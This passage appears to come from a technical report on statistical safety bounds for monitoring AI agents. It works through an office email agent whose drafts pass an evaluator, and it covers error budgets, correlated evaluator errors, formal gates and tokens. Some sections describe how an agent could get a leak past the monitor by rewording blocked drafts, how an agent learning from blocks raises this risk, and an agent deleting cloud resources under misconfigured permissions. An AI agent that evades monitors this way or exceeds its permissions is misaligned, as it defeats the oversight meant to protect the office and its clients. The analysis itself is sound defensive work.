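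Justifying the probabilities is the hard part. The third requirement covers every state, so the office needs an upper limit on how often the agent opens files and on how often it leaks from them, whatever it has done before. Engineers can often derive such limits from a physical model of a machine. For a language model, they would have to estimate the limits from past runs, so the bound would be only as reliable as those estimates.

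### Ville's inequality

The proof of γ + cT uses Ville's inequality, the general form of the casino argument used earlier for Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable casino. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at W₀ has probability at most W₀/λ of ever reaching λ. Suppose a gambler starts with W₀, can't go into debt, and goes home as soon as she has λ. Her expected final wealth is at most W₀. It is also at least λ times the probability that she reaches λ, so that probability is at most W₀/λ.

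The score B isn't quite a supermartingale, since it may rise by c per step. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) fixes this for control systems by adding an allowance that shrinks over time. After k steps, let

Wₖ = B(sₖ) + c(T − k)

Each step raises B by at most c in expectation and lowers the allowance by exactly c, so W doesn't rise in expectation. W starts at no more than γ + cT and is at least 1 whenever the system is unsafe. Ville's inequality with λ = 1 then gives the result. The bound covers the highest value of W over the period, so an unsafe state counts even if the system later leaves it.

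If c = 0, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most γ. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas introduced this method in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), where they call the function B a "barrier certificate". Their *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007) combines it with a worst-case version, which shows that no path from the start states reaches an unsafe one. For systems whose equations are polynomials, a computer can find such functions by convex optimisation.

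Jagtap and colleagues allow c to be positive because c = 0 requires a stable system in which random disturbances vanish once it settles at its resting point. A thermostat might come close to this, but the office agent doesn't, because on any day it may write an unsafe draft that the evaluator misses.

### Constant risk and shrinking budgets

Shen and colleagues prove that a violation is eventually certain if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. Suppose that after any history without a violation, the chance of one at step k is at least hₖ. The chance of completing n steps without a violation is then at most (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), which is at most e^−(h₁ + … + hₙ). If the sum of the hₖ grows without limit, this chance falls to zero. A constant rate of 2 in 100,000 meets that condition, so an office that ran the agent forever would be certain to have a leak.

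A risk that is always above zero does not have this effect if it shrinks quickly enough. Suppose the chance of a leak at draft k is at most

ε / (k(k + 1))

These terms add up to ε over an infinite number of drafts, because each equals ε/k − ε/(k + 1) and all but the first ε cancel. With ε = 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that no leak ever happens. An office could hardly keep to this error budget with a learned evaluator. By the last draft of the first year, the allowed risk for that draft is about 3 in 10 trillion, which requires a β of 3 in 10 billion if π stays at 0.001. A fixed horizon is easier because the office can divide the 1% equally among the year's 182,500 drafts.

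The 12.4% rate for GPT-5.5 is an average over scenarios, so it doesn't show that every such agent is bound to fail. If the rate were 12.4% after every safe history, the chance of at least one breach in ten resumed tasks would be 73%. But the model may fail nearly always in some scenarios and never in others, and a user who encountered only scenarios where it never fails would be safe indefinitely.

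Shen and colleagues' remedy, STAR-Guard, uses a language model to store the user's rules and retrieve the relevant ones when a task resumes. A deterministic program then checks each action against those rules before it takes effect. With GPT-5.5, they observed no breaches of the kind they studied in five runs of each scenario. Since repeated runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike, it is more cautious to count the 103 scenarios than every run, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the breach rate. They acknowledge that even an exact checking program can still let a violation through if the language model failed to store the rule.

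### Budgets for repeated tests

Error budgets are more practical for statistical tests, because a tester can lower the chance of a wrong acceptance by requiring more evidence. Any system that goes through many versions needs one, because each test is another chance to accept a bad version, as with the office's 100 prompts.

Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, study agents that save the answer to a chain of reasoning and reuse it later. They point out that a fixed error rate for each saved answer limits the risk from any one candidate, but the agent will eventually accept a bad one. They therefore define safety as a limit on the chance of accepting any bad candidate during a period in which the underlying facts stay the same. This limit applies to each period separately, so with a limit of 5% per period, the chance of at least one bad acceptance over 14 periods could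 be as high as 51%.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the change is useful. Such proofs are hardly ever available for learned systems. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. They divide a total budget η among the attempts, for example by giving attempt k the share

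ηₖ = η / (k(k + 1))

(The original notation is δ for η and αₖ for ηₖ.) Each test must have at most an ηₖ chance of accepting a non-improvement, given everything that happened before it. By the union bound, the chance of accepting at least one non-improvement is then at most η, even though each proposal depends on earlier results.

One of their tests uses Ville's inequality directly. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction of it on each fresh example. If the new version scores X higher than the current one, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λX, where λ is the fraction bet and X lies between −1 and 1. If the new version is no better on average, the wealth is a supermartingale, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/ηₖ is at most ηₖ. The system accepts the change when the wealth reaches that level, and the tester may check the results at any time. With a budget of 5%, the required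 wealth is 40 for attempt 1, 120 for attempt 2 and 2,200 for attempt 10.

The other test fixes the number of examples in advance. It counts the examples that only the new version gets right and those that only the current version gets right, then computes how likely the new version would be to get a lead this large if each of these examples were equally likely to favor either version. The system accepts the change if that probability is at most ηₖ.

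The guarantee also requires the system to reserve ηₖ before it sees any results, and to count the shares used by failed or interrupted attempts. The system must not be able to alter the test, the test data or the record of the shares already used. The tester can draw from the same pool of labelled examples again if the new version is fixed before each fresh random draw, but the result then applies only to that pool.

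Wu, Yin and colleagues tested a system that adjusts the settings of a numerical integration program. The score is the share of 36 integrals that the program computes accurately enough. They ran 2,000 trials of 40 rounds each. When the system accepted any change that looked better on eight examples, 76.5% of trials included at least one accepted change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, no trials did, and the final score was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but the system needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each change also led to no wrong acceptances and needed fewer evaluations than the error budget.

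In simulations with random gains and losses, the budget reduced wrong acceptances but also blocked useful changes. Wrong acceptances occurred in 0.15–0.20% of trials with the budget, compared with 3.35–3.95% for the plain 5% test. Nearly all of the difference came from changes that had no effect, and both methods accepted harmful changes extremely rarely. When the largest possible gain was small, the system accepted an average of 0.32 useful changes per trial with the budget, instead of 1.30. For a gain of that size, the chance of passing the betting test fell from 29% at the 5% level to under 5% at the tenth attempt.

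The third experiment tested two changes to a real image classifier. The first raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and passed, while the second made almost no difference and failed. This shows that the procedure works in practice, but two attempts are too few to test a claim about long-run error rates. Wu, Yin and colleagues also kept several earlier training runs only as exploratory results, because the recorded evidence doesn't support the acceptances.

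They also prove that if the budget is finite and the evidence for each attempt is limited in a certain way, the system will almost surely accept only finitely many changes. The bound is much too loose to predict when the system would stop accepting them. Scrivens studies a related conflict between safety and continued improvement for gates in general.

The guarantee concerns changes that do not improve the score, but a change that does improve it can still be unsafe. Suppose the office scores its evaluator by the share of all drafts it judges correctly. A new version halves the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% and doubles the miss rate from 2% to 4%. Its accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.5%, so a Statistical Gödel Machine would be right to accept it, but the office would then expect 7.3 leaks a year instead of 3.65. Wu, Yin and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic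 losses. An office could use the method for safety by making the miss rate the score, but it would then need enough labelled leaks to test every proposed change.

### Random errors and blind spots

If an evaluator's verdicts vary from run to run, the office can run it several times on each draft and block any draft that is flagged at least once. How much this helps depends on why the evaluator misses leaks. Let q be the chance that a single run misses a particular unsafe draft. The miss rate for one run, β, is the average of q over unsafe drafts, and the miss rate after m independent runs is the average of qᵐ.

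If q is 0.02 for every unsafe draft, three runs reduce the miss rate from 2% to 0.0008%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues derive the same exponential decline for repeated calls to a critic that filters out bad reasoning steps. (Their β is the chance that the critic rejects a bad step, so their (1 − β)ᵐ is qᵐ here.) At the other extreme, q might be 1 for 2% of unsafe drafts and 0 for the rest, in which case the miss rate stays at 2% even after a thousand runs. In between, the evaluator might always miss 1% of unsafe drafts and miss the others at random about 1% of the time. Three runs then lower the miss rate from 2% to just over 1%, and further runs hardly change it.

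Repeated attempts at programming problems show the same kind of limit. In an experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, a small language model solved 67.0% of 500 software tasks with one attempt per task. Eight attempts included a correct solution for 79.0% of tasks, and sixteen attempts for 79.2%. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, eight attempts would almost always include a correct solution.

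Repeated verdicts from the same judge can be highly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled each judge several times on which of two answers was better. On one dataset, the correlation between a judge's errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with a majority vote of three and 48.2% with a majority vote of five. The judges were rating general quality, so these results don't give a miss rate for leaks, but they suggest that most of a judge's errors are systematic. Different judges also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

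Extra runs also cause more false alarms. If the evaluator flags 1% of harmless drafts at random, five runs flag about 4.9% of them, so the office would have to review about 25 harmless emails a day instead of five.

### Repeated proposals after a block

When the agent rewords a blocked draft and tries again, the repetition works in the leak's favour. Suppose the evaluator misses each version of a particular leak with probability q, independently of its other verdicts. The chance that the leak gets out within j attempts is

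1 − (1 − q)ʲ

and the office's overall figure is the average of this over all the leaks the agent attempts. With q = 0.02 for every leak, this is the 18% found earlier for ten attempts, and slightly better than even odds for 35. If the agent makes up to ten attempts at each of the 182.5 leaks it drafts in a year, the office should expect about 33 to get out.

The table gives the expected number of leaks per year for three evaluators, each with a β of 2% on a single run. The last column assumes that the evaluator makes the same systematic errors on every rewording.

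| Cause of the misses | One run, one attempt | Three runs per draft | One run, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 3.65 | 0.0015 | 33 |
| Half random, half systematic | 3.65 | 1.8 | 19 |
| All systematic | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.65 |

Random errors are therefore easy to reduce by running the evaluator again, but an agent can also exploit them by trying repeatedly. With unlimited attempts, every leak eventually gets past the evaluator unless its q is exactly zero.

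The formula underestimates the risk if the agent learns from each block. Suppose its first version has a 2% chance of getting through, and the chance doubles with each new version, to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. The probability that the leak gets out within five attempts is then 51%, compared with 10% if the chance had stayed at 2%. To bound this risk, testers would have to measure the miss rate on drafts that the agent writes after a block. The office can avoid most of the problem by allowing no further attempts at a blocked email until a person has looked at it.

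## How to combine several checks whose errors may be related

The office could add a cheaper language model as a second evaluator and send a draft only if both evaluators pass it. Suppose the text evaluator misses 2% of unsafe drafts and the cheaper one misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of unsafe drafts, and the office should expect one leak every five or six years. But if the cheaper evaluator misses every unsafe draft that the text evaluator misses, both still miss 2%, and the office should expect 3.65 leaks a year, as before.

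### The range of possible joint miss rates

Let β₁ and β₂ be the two miss rates and β₁₂ the share of unsafe drafts that both evaluators miss. Out of 1,000 unsafe drafts, the text evaluator misses 20 and the cheaper one misses 50. The drafts that both miss are among the 20, so there are at most 20 of them. There may also be none, because 20 and 50 add up to far less than 1,000 and the two groups need not overlap. If the evaluators missed 600 and 700, at least 300 drafts would have to be in both groups. In general,

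max(0, β₁ + β₂ − 1) ≤ β₁₂ ≤ min(β₁, β₂)

These limits are the Fréchet bounds. The two miss rates alone are not enough to narrow them, because either limit can occur.

The position within the range depends on whether the evaluators find the same drafts difficult. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, give the formula

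β₁₂ = β₁β₂ + Cov(q₁, q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the evaluators' chances of missing a particular unsafe draft. The covariance is positive if drafts that are hard for one evaluator tend to be hard for the other.

In the earlier example, 90% of unsafe drafts quote a document and 10% use a code name. The text evaluator misses 0.5% of the quotations and 15.5% of the code names. The table shows three possible second evaluators, each with an overall miss rate of 5%. Its figures apply when the two evaluators' errors are independent within each kind of draft.

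| Second evaluator | Quotations missed | Code names missed | Unsafe drafts that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak on code names | 2% | 32% | 0.51% |
| Equally good on both | 5% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Strong on code names | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The best partner leaves about a sixteenth as many leaks as the worst, even though all three would score the same if tested alone. The office should therefore choose a second evaluator based on how well it performs on the drafts that the text evaluator misses. But it shouldn't assume the pair is complementary, because Littlewood and Povyakalo expect the covariance to be positive in general and know of no way to claim with high confidence that it is negative for a particular system.

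### How to measure joint misses

The simplest solution is to treat the pair as a single evaluator. Testers run both on the same unsafe drafts, count the drafts that both miss, and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound from that count. Suppose the text evaluator misses 20 of 1,000 drafts and the second evaluator misses 5 of those 20. The estimated joint miss rate β₁₂ is 0.5%, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.05%. The second evaluator misses 25% of the drafts that the text evaluator misses, compared with 5% of all the unsafe drafts.

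As with a single evaluator, the testers can't rely on leaks that the text evaluator caught in live traffic.

This method needs no assumption about dependence, but it takes as much testing as showing that a single evaluator has the same miss rate. To show that β₁₂ is at most 0.1%, the testers need about 3,000 unsafe drafts without a joint miss. Testing each evaluator separately and multiplying their miss rates would take far fewer drafts, but it assumes independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify this assumption for separately written programs at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

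### An experiment with 27 programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

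Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After each program had passed its own set of 200 random test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

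The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In the most extreme pair, a program from Virginia failed on 323 cases and one from Irvine failed on all of them, which is the largest overlap possible (the Fréchet upper limit). Under independence, the expected number of joint failures for this pair would be 0.3.

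Redundancy still helped on average. The published counts imply that a typical program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and that two programs picked at random failed together on about 13. If their failures had been independent, that second figure would have been about 0.4. Multiplying the failure rates would therefore have underestimated the risk of both failing together by a factor of about 36.

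Some of the joint failures came from the same gap in reasoning. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer left out one of these angles. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Shared mistakes don't always cause many joint failures. Four programs wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this mistake made two or more of them fail together in only eight cases.

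Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The experiment is still strong evidence against assuming independence without testing it, because the programmers worked separately, yet their programs failed together.

### Language models that fail together

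Different language models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of benchmarks and 60% on another, at least about double the baseline. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. An office that pairs the two best models available may therefore gain less than it expects.

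When evaluators answer yes or no, all those that are wrong give the same answer, so for a gate, how often they are all wrong at once matters more than whether their wrong answers match. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only about 3 questions in 100,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

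Using a second evaluator from another company may not prevent both from failing on the same cases. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic were all wrong on six of 46 questions. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

### Combined risk when the dependence is unknown

Two evaluators let a leak through only if both err. Many other risks arise if any one of several things goes wrong. In the earlier example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, separate cut-offs of 0.50 pass two messages with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being sensitive. The chance that at least one is sensitive is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or 0.59, if the two are independent. It rises to 0.70 if they are never sensitive together, and falls to 0.45 if the second is sensitive only when the first is. The general limits are

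max(p₁, p₂) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + p₂)

Positive dependence makes it more likely that both evaluators miss a leak, but less likely that at least one of two messages is sensitive. An agent's work usually combines both kinds of risk, so no single assumption about dependence is always cautious. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead compute the worst case for each sequence of actions.

The starting point is the Clopper–Pearson bound on each tool's error rate, which applies to a single use of the tool. If a redaction tool fails on 10% of files, running it twice on the same file doesn't reduce the failure rate to 1%, because it will probably miss the same passage again.

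The monitor then records how sensitive information could pass from one file to another. Suppose the agent redacts file A, adds file B to the result, and emails the combined file to a vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. The redacted version of A is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed. The combined file is sensitive if either the redacted version or B is. The monitor represents these rules as a derivation graph, in which arrows connect each fact to the facts that follow from it.

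The highest possible risk then comes from a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums. The unknowns are the probabilities of every combination of facts, such as "A sensitive, B not sensitive, redaction fails". These probabilities must add up to 1 and agree with the three given probabilities. Within those constraints, the program maximises the total probability of the combinations that cause a leak.

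| Situation | Leak? | Probability under independence | Probability in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is sensitive | Yes | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| B is not sensitive, but A is and the redaction fails | Yes | 0.072 | 0.100 |
| Anything else | No | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Total risk of a leak | | 0.272 | 0.300 |

In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is sensitive and B is not, so every failure causes a leak that would not have happened otherwise. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would stop this email if it used the worst-case risk, but would allow it if it used the risk calculated under independence. The gap can be much larger when a leak requires several failures at once. If five failures each have probability 0.1, the risk that all five occur is 1 in 100,000 under independence and 1 in 10 in the worst case.

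Each extra fact doubles the number of combinations, so with 30 facts the exact program has about a billion unknowns. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore also use a smaller semidefinite program that includes only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. For 30 facts, that is 496 numbers, plus a few more if the engineer specifies how some facts are related. Every genuine set of probabilities satisfies the smaller program's constraints, but some impossible sets do too, so its maximum can be too high but never too low. It may block a harmless action, but it won't allow an action whose worst-case risk is above the limit.

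### Tests of the worst-case method

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the program that needs less computation on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 agent runs, among other tasks. They treated the exact program's answers as correct and left out sequences too complex for it. For the shell commands, the table shows the share of actions with risk above the limit that each method blocked. The simulation that assumes independence appears twice, once from the main comparison, which drew each input probability at random from a range, and once from a later run, which used the top of the range.

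| Risk limit | Separate cut-offs | Independence, random values | Independence, highest values | Cheaper program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71.6% | 60.0% | 95.8% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70.2% | 70.2% | 83.0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 93.9% | 63.6% | 93.9% | 100% |

Much of the simulation's poor result in the main comparison therefore came from using lower input probabilities, not from assuming independence. The 100% for the program that needs less computation follows from its design, so the share of its blocks that were justified is more informative. That share was at least 98% at every limit on the shell commands and agent runs. Decisions took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 1 to 7 seconds for Praline, an earlier method, although Praline was faster on a separate set of cryptographic software tasks.

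Assuming independence can also block too much. When the researchers specified that all the input files tended to be sensitive together, only 61% of the simulation's blocks at the 0.2 limit were justified, compared with 98% of the blocks by the less computationally demanding program.

In these tests, the program that needs less computation closely matches the exact one. The tests don't measure how many real leaks it would prevent, because Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier probabilities and redaction failure rates at random. The researchers acknowledge that the bound can rise to 1 over a long run, even if every error rate is small. They also acknowledge that the method needs a rule for each tool, which is hard to provide when an agent writes its own scripts.

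The guarantee also assumes that attackers cannot make a tool fail more often, although they may know the policy and the failure rates and influence what the agent reads. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say this assumption could be justified if the tools receive only trusted inputs or resist manipulation, but they leave it to other work to establish whether real tools do. If an attacker could write file A so that the redaction failed half the time, the worst-case risk would be 0.70, but the monitor would still calculate 0.30.

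For the office's two evaluators, the exact program would give the Fréchet limit of 2%. The cheaper evaluator would therefore not improve the guarantee unless the office had evidence about how the errors are related.

### A second check that may be perfect

A different kind of second check can avoid this problem. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies systems that pair a complex component, which will sometimes fail, with one so simple that it may never fail. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

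The office could do something similar to prevent leaks of customers' account numbers, which always have 16 digits. A short program, the digit rule, blocks any draft that contains 16 digits in a row, ignoring spaces and punctuation. The text evaluator still checks every draft and misses 2% of those with account numbers. Let ρ be the probability that the digit rule is imperfect, meaning it would pass at least one draft with an account number. For example, it might fail to recognise digits from another script.

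Littlewood and Rushby's argument has three steps:

1. An account number gets out only if both checks miss it. This can't happen if the digit rule is perfect.
2. If the digit rule is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it misses everything the text evaluator misses. The chance of a joint miss is then at most the chance that the text evaluator misses the draft and the digit rule is imperfect.
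3. The digit rule is either perfect or not, and this is the same for every draft. If β is known, learning that the digit rule has a flaw therefore says nothing about whether the text evaluator will miss the next unsafe draft. The two probabilities can be multiplied:

P(both miss an unsafe draft) ≤ βρ

With β = 0.02 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0002, a hundredth of the Fréchet limit for the two language models. The third step would not work for those models, because a miss by one suggests that the draft is difficult, so the other is more likely to miss the violation too.

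Littlewood and Rushby consider one demand at a time, but the same reasoning gives a bound for a whole year. Suppose the agent writes 182.5 drafts containing account numbers each year. The text evaluator alone would miss at least one with probability 97%. But an account number can get out only if the digit rule has a flaw, so the chance of any such leak that year is at most 0.97 × 0.01, just under 1%. The chance stays below 1% however long the agent runs, provided the rule and the form of the account numbers don't change. This would meet the office's yearly target for this kind of leak.

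The result depends heavily on ρ. Littlewood and Rushby interpret it as the share of imperfect programs among all those the same development process might have produced for the same task. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for software with extensive formal verification, but note that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. Tests can support a low value, but a single failure proves the program imperfect, and the developers must then replace it.

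### When the product is valid

To count as "perfect", a rule must catch every violation, including those its written specification leaves out. If the office knows that people sometimes write account numbers out in words, the digit rule is certainly imperfect, even if the code does exactly what its designers intended. Then ρ = 1, and the bound is β again.

The 1997 incident on American Airlines Flight 903 shows how much the choice of property to check matters, although the error there was a false alarm. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor, which worked as specified according to Littlewood and Rushby, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

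The two checks must also have no common cause of failure. If both read text that the same program extracts from each email, and that program skips images, both will miss an account number in a screenshot. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C that some shared fault makes both checks fail. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C)βρ

With C = 0.001, the office's bound rises from 0.0002 to about 0.0012, of which 0.001 comes from the shared fault. In their own example, the complex component fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and C is 1 in 100,000. The total is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. Improving either component would do little unless the engineers could also justify a lower C.

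β must also cover everything the agent does before a leak gets out. If the agent can reword a blocked draft and try up to ten times, the relevant figure is the chance that the text evaluator misses at least one version. With independent errors this is 18%, so the bound is 0.18 × 0.01 = 0.0018 for each leak the agent attempts.

Finally, the simple product βρ requires known values of β and ρ. In practice both are uncertain, and may be uncertain for the same reason. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the account-number format well (β = 0.01, ρ = 0.001) or badly (β = 0.03, ρ = 0.019). The averages are still 0.02 and 0.01, but the average of the product is 0.00029, higher than the 0.0002 obtained by multiplying the averages.

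Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid estimating this dependence by using a method that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% sure that β is below 0.03 and 90% sure that ρ is below 0.01, she can be at least 85% sure that the joint miss rate is below 0.0003. But if β and ρ could both be as high as 1 when the claims are wrong, Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula for the average joint miss rate gives an upper limit of about 5%, which is higher than the text evaluator's own estimated miss rate. To reduce this limit, the assessor would have to rule out the worst values, for example by showing that β is certainly below 0.1.

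## When a check can have no false negatives

The digit rule helped because it might miss nothing. For the office agent, "no unsafe email gets past the gate" means that every email goes through the gate and that the gate's verdict is right. Programmers can design the system to force every email through the gate, and can prove that it does. The verdict can be exact for a rule about labels or addresses, but not for the text evaluator, which misses 2% of unsafe drafts.

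### Every action goes through the gate

In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that checks every request. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need this kind of enforcement from the software around the model, because training alone provides only statistical tendencies. The paper also warns against relying on a single trusted component. The Morris Worm, which spread across the internet in 1988, showed that a system can meet its local assumptions and still fail badly on an open network.

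*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes agent software with a monitor of this kind. A "release gate" is a set of automated tests that programmers write before building a feature and that must pass before the feature ships. The most important tests cover a token system. The monitor issues a signed, single-use token for each action it allows, and the component that carries out actions does nothing without a token.

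In the office, the mail server would refuse any email without a token. The token would have to cover the exact text, recipients and attachments. If it covered only the draft's reference number, the agent could add a paragraph after the check.

Soni wrote a small model of the token system and had a program examine all 291 states the model can reach. None of them includes an action taken without a valid token, after a supervisor's stop order, or with a token the agent has already used. A faulty program might report this for any model, so Soni also tested it on three deliberately broken models. It found an action without a token in 4 steps, an action after a stop order in 8, and a reused token in 5.

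The tests also replay records of the software's runs through the model, and fail if the model rejects one. The model accepted a million legal runs and rejected a hand-made one that bypassed the monitor. The million runs were synthetic, so they are only weak evidence that the model matches the software in real use. Over six later releases, the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and the token system passed its checks every time. Soni acknowledges that future releases could still fail, that the proof covers only a small model, and that nobody else has graded the results.

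The proof also does not cover the learned function that scores how risky an action is. If that function gives a leak a low score, the monitor issues a token and the mail server sends the email. An office with this system and the same text evaluator would still have an expected 3.65 leaks a year, each with a valid token.

Another of Soni's rules lets the software make its own policy stricter but requires a person to approve any loosening. This guarantees only that, if the scores stay the same, a lower cut-off will catch every draft that a higher one would. The number of remaining misses has to be measured. In a test with malicious instructions, Soni's system blocked all 432 attacks, which supports a 95% upper bound of 0.7% on the success rate of similar attacks.

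Soni plans to add statistical bounds on the monitor's miss rate, β. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves such a bound for agents that use tools. It applies conformal risk control to known violations to set a cut-off that keeps β at or below ε/T. By the union bound, the chance of a violation in an episode of T actions is then at most ε, on average over calibration samples. For ten actions and a tolerance ε of 5%, β can be at most 0.5%, which requires at least 199 known violations.

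The bound does not use the base rate, so it holds even if every action is a violation. To meet its target of 1% over 182,500 drafts, the office would need more than 18 million unsafe drafts in the calibration set. If it could rely on a base rate of π = 0.001, about 18,000 would be enough.

### Exact rules and wrong facts

A check that enforces a rule about labels, permissions or amounts can have a false-negative rate (β) of exactly zero, measured against the rule as written. The rule can still fail to achieve its purpose if the facts it relies on are wrong or if it leaves something out.

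| Rule | Guarantee | How the purpose can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Block attachments labelled confidential | No labelled file goes out | Somebody forgot to label a file |
| Send only to approved addresses | No email goes to any other address | A former supplier is still on the list |
| Pay at most $500 at a time | No single payment is above $500 | The agent pays a $4,000 bill in ten parts |

Suppose the office agent tries to attach confidential files to 200 drafts a year, and 3% of these files have no label. The label rule blocks 194 of the drafts and passes 6. It checks labels without error but misses 3% of the confidential attachments, a higher miss rate than the text evaluator's. To estimate that 3%, somebody would have to search the unlabelled files for confidential ones, which is as much work as searching passed emails for leaks.

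The payment rule is easier to repair. The office can include each supplier's running total in the state and allow a payment only if the new total stays within a monthly limit. Staying within the limit is then an inductive invariant, provided the gate handles one payment at a time. If it checks two payments of $300 at once, each against a total of zero, both pass and the total reaches $600.

Wrong permissions may have caused a failure at Amazon. According to Ng and colleagues, press reports said engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, try to delete and recreate part of a cloud service before a 13-hour disruption. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame and said somebody had misconfigured the access controls. If the controls were misconfigured, even an access check that worked perfectly would have let the agent proceed.

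Ng and colleagues argue that failures of formal rules are easier to deal with than failures of learned ones, because they are visible and people can fix them within hours. That is true when a service goes down, but a missing label can be as hard to notice as a miss by the text evaluator, because the log shows only that the file had no label and the rule passed it. Still, once someone notices the error and the office labels the file, the rule will block it every time, whereas a new prompt for the evaluator might fix one miss and cause others.

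### Scrivens's argument against learned gates

The difference between exact and learned checks matters most when a system changes itself, since a bad change can affect everything it does afterwards. Scrivens argues that a learned gate on such changes must eventually let too many unsafe ones through or reject nearly all the safe ones. Let βₙ be the share of unsafe changes that the gate accepts at step n, and 1 − αₙ the share of safe changes that it accepts. Scrivens requires two things:

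1. β₁ + β₂ + β₃ + … is finite, so the system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change.
2. (1 − α₁) + (1 − α₂) + (1 − α₃) + … is infinite, so the system doesn't stop improving.

The argument assumes that the gate sees only certain features of a change, and that safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features. In other words, any set of feature values that safe changes sometimes have is also one that unsafe changes sometimes have. Let ℓ(x) be how many times more common the features x are among safe changes than among unsafe ones. If ℓ were never above 10, a gate that accepted 0.1% of unsafe changes could accept at most 1% of safe ones. In general ℓ has no such maximum, but if very high values are rare enough, Hölder's inequality gives

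1 − αₙ ≤ C βₙʰ

where C and h depend on how much the two groups overlap, and h is between 0 and 1. (Scrivens writes β for h.)

For example, suppose the gate scores each change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Then h = 2/3 with C = 2.72 is one valid choice. If the gate accepts 0.1% of unsafe changes, the bound implies that it accepts at most 2.7% of safe ones, while the true maximum is 1.8%.

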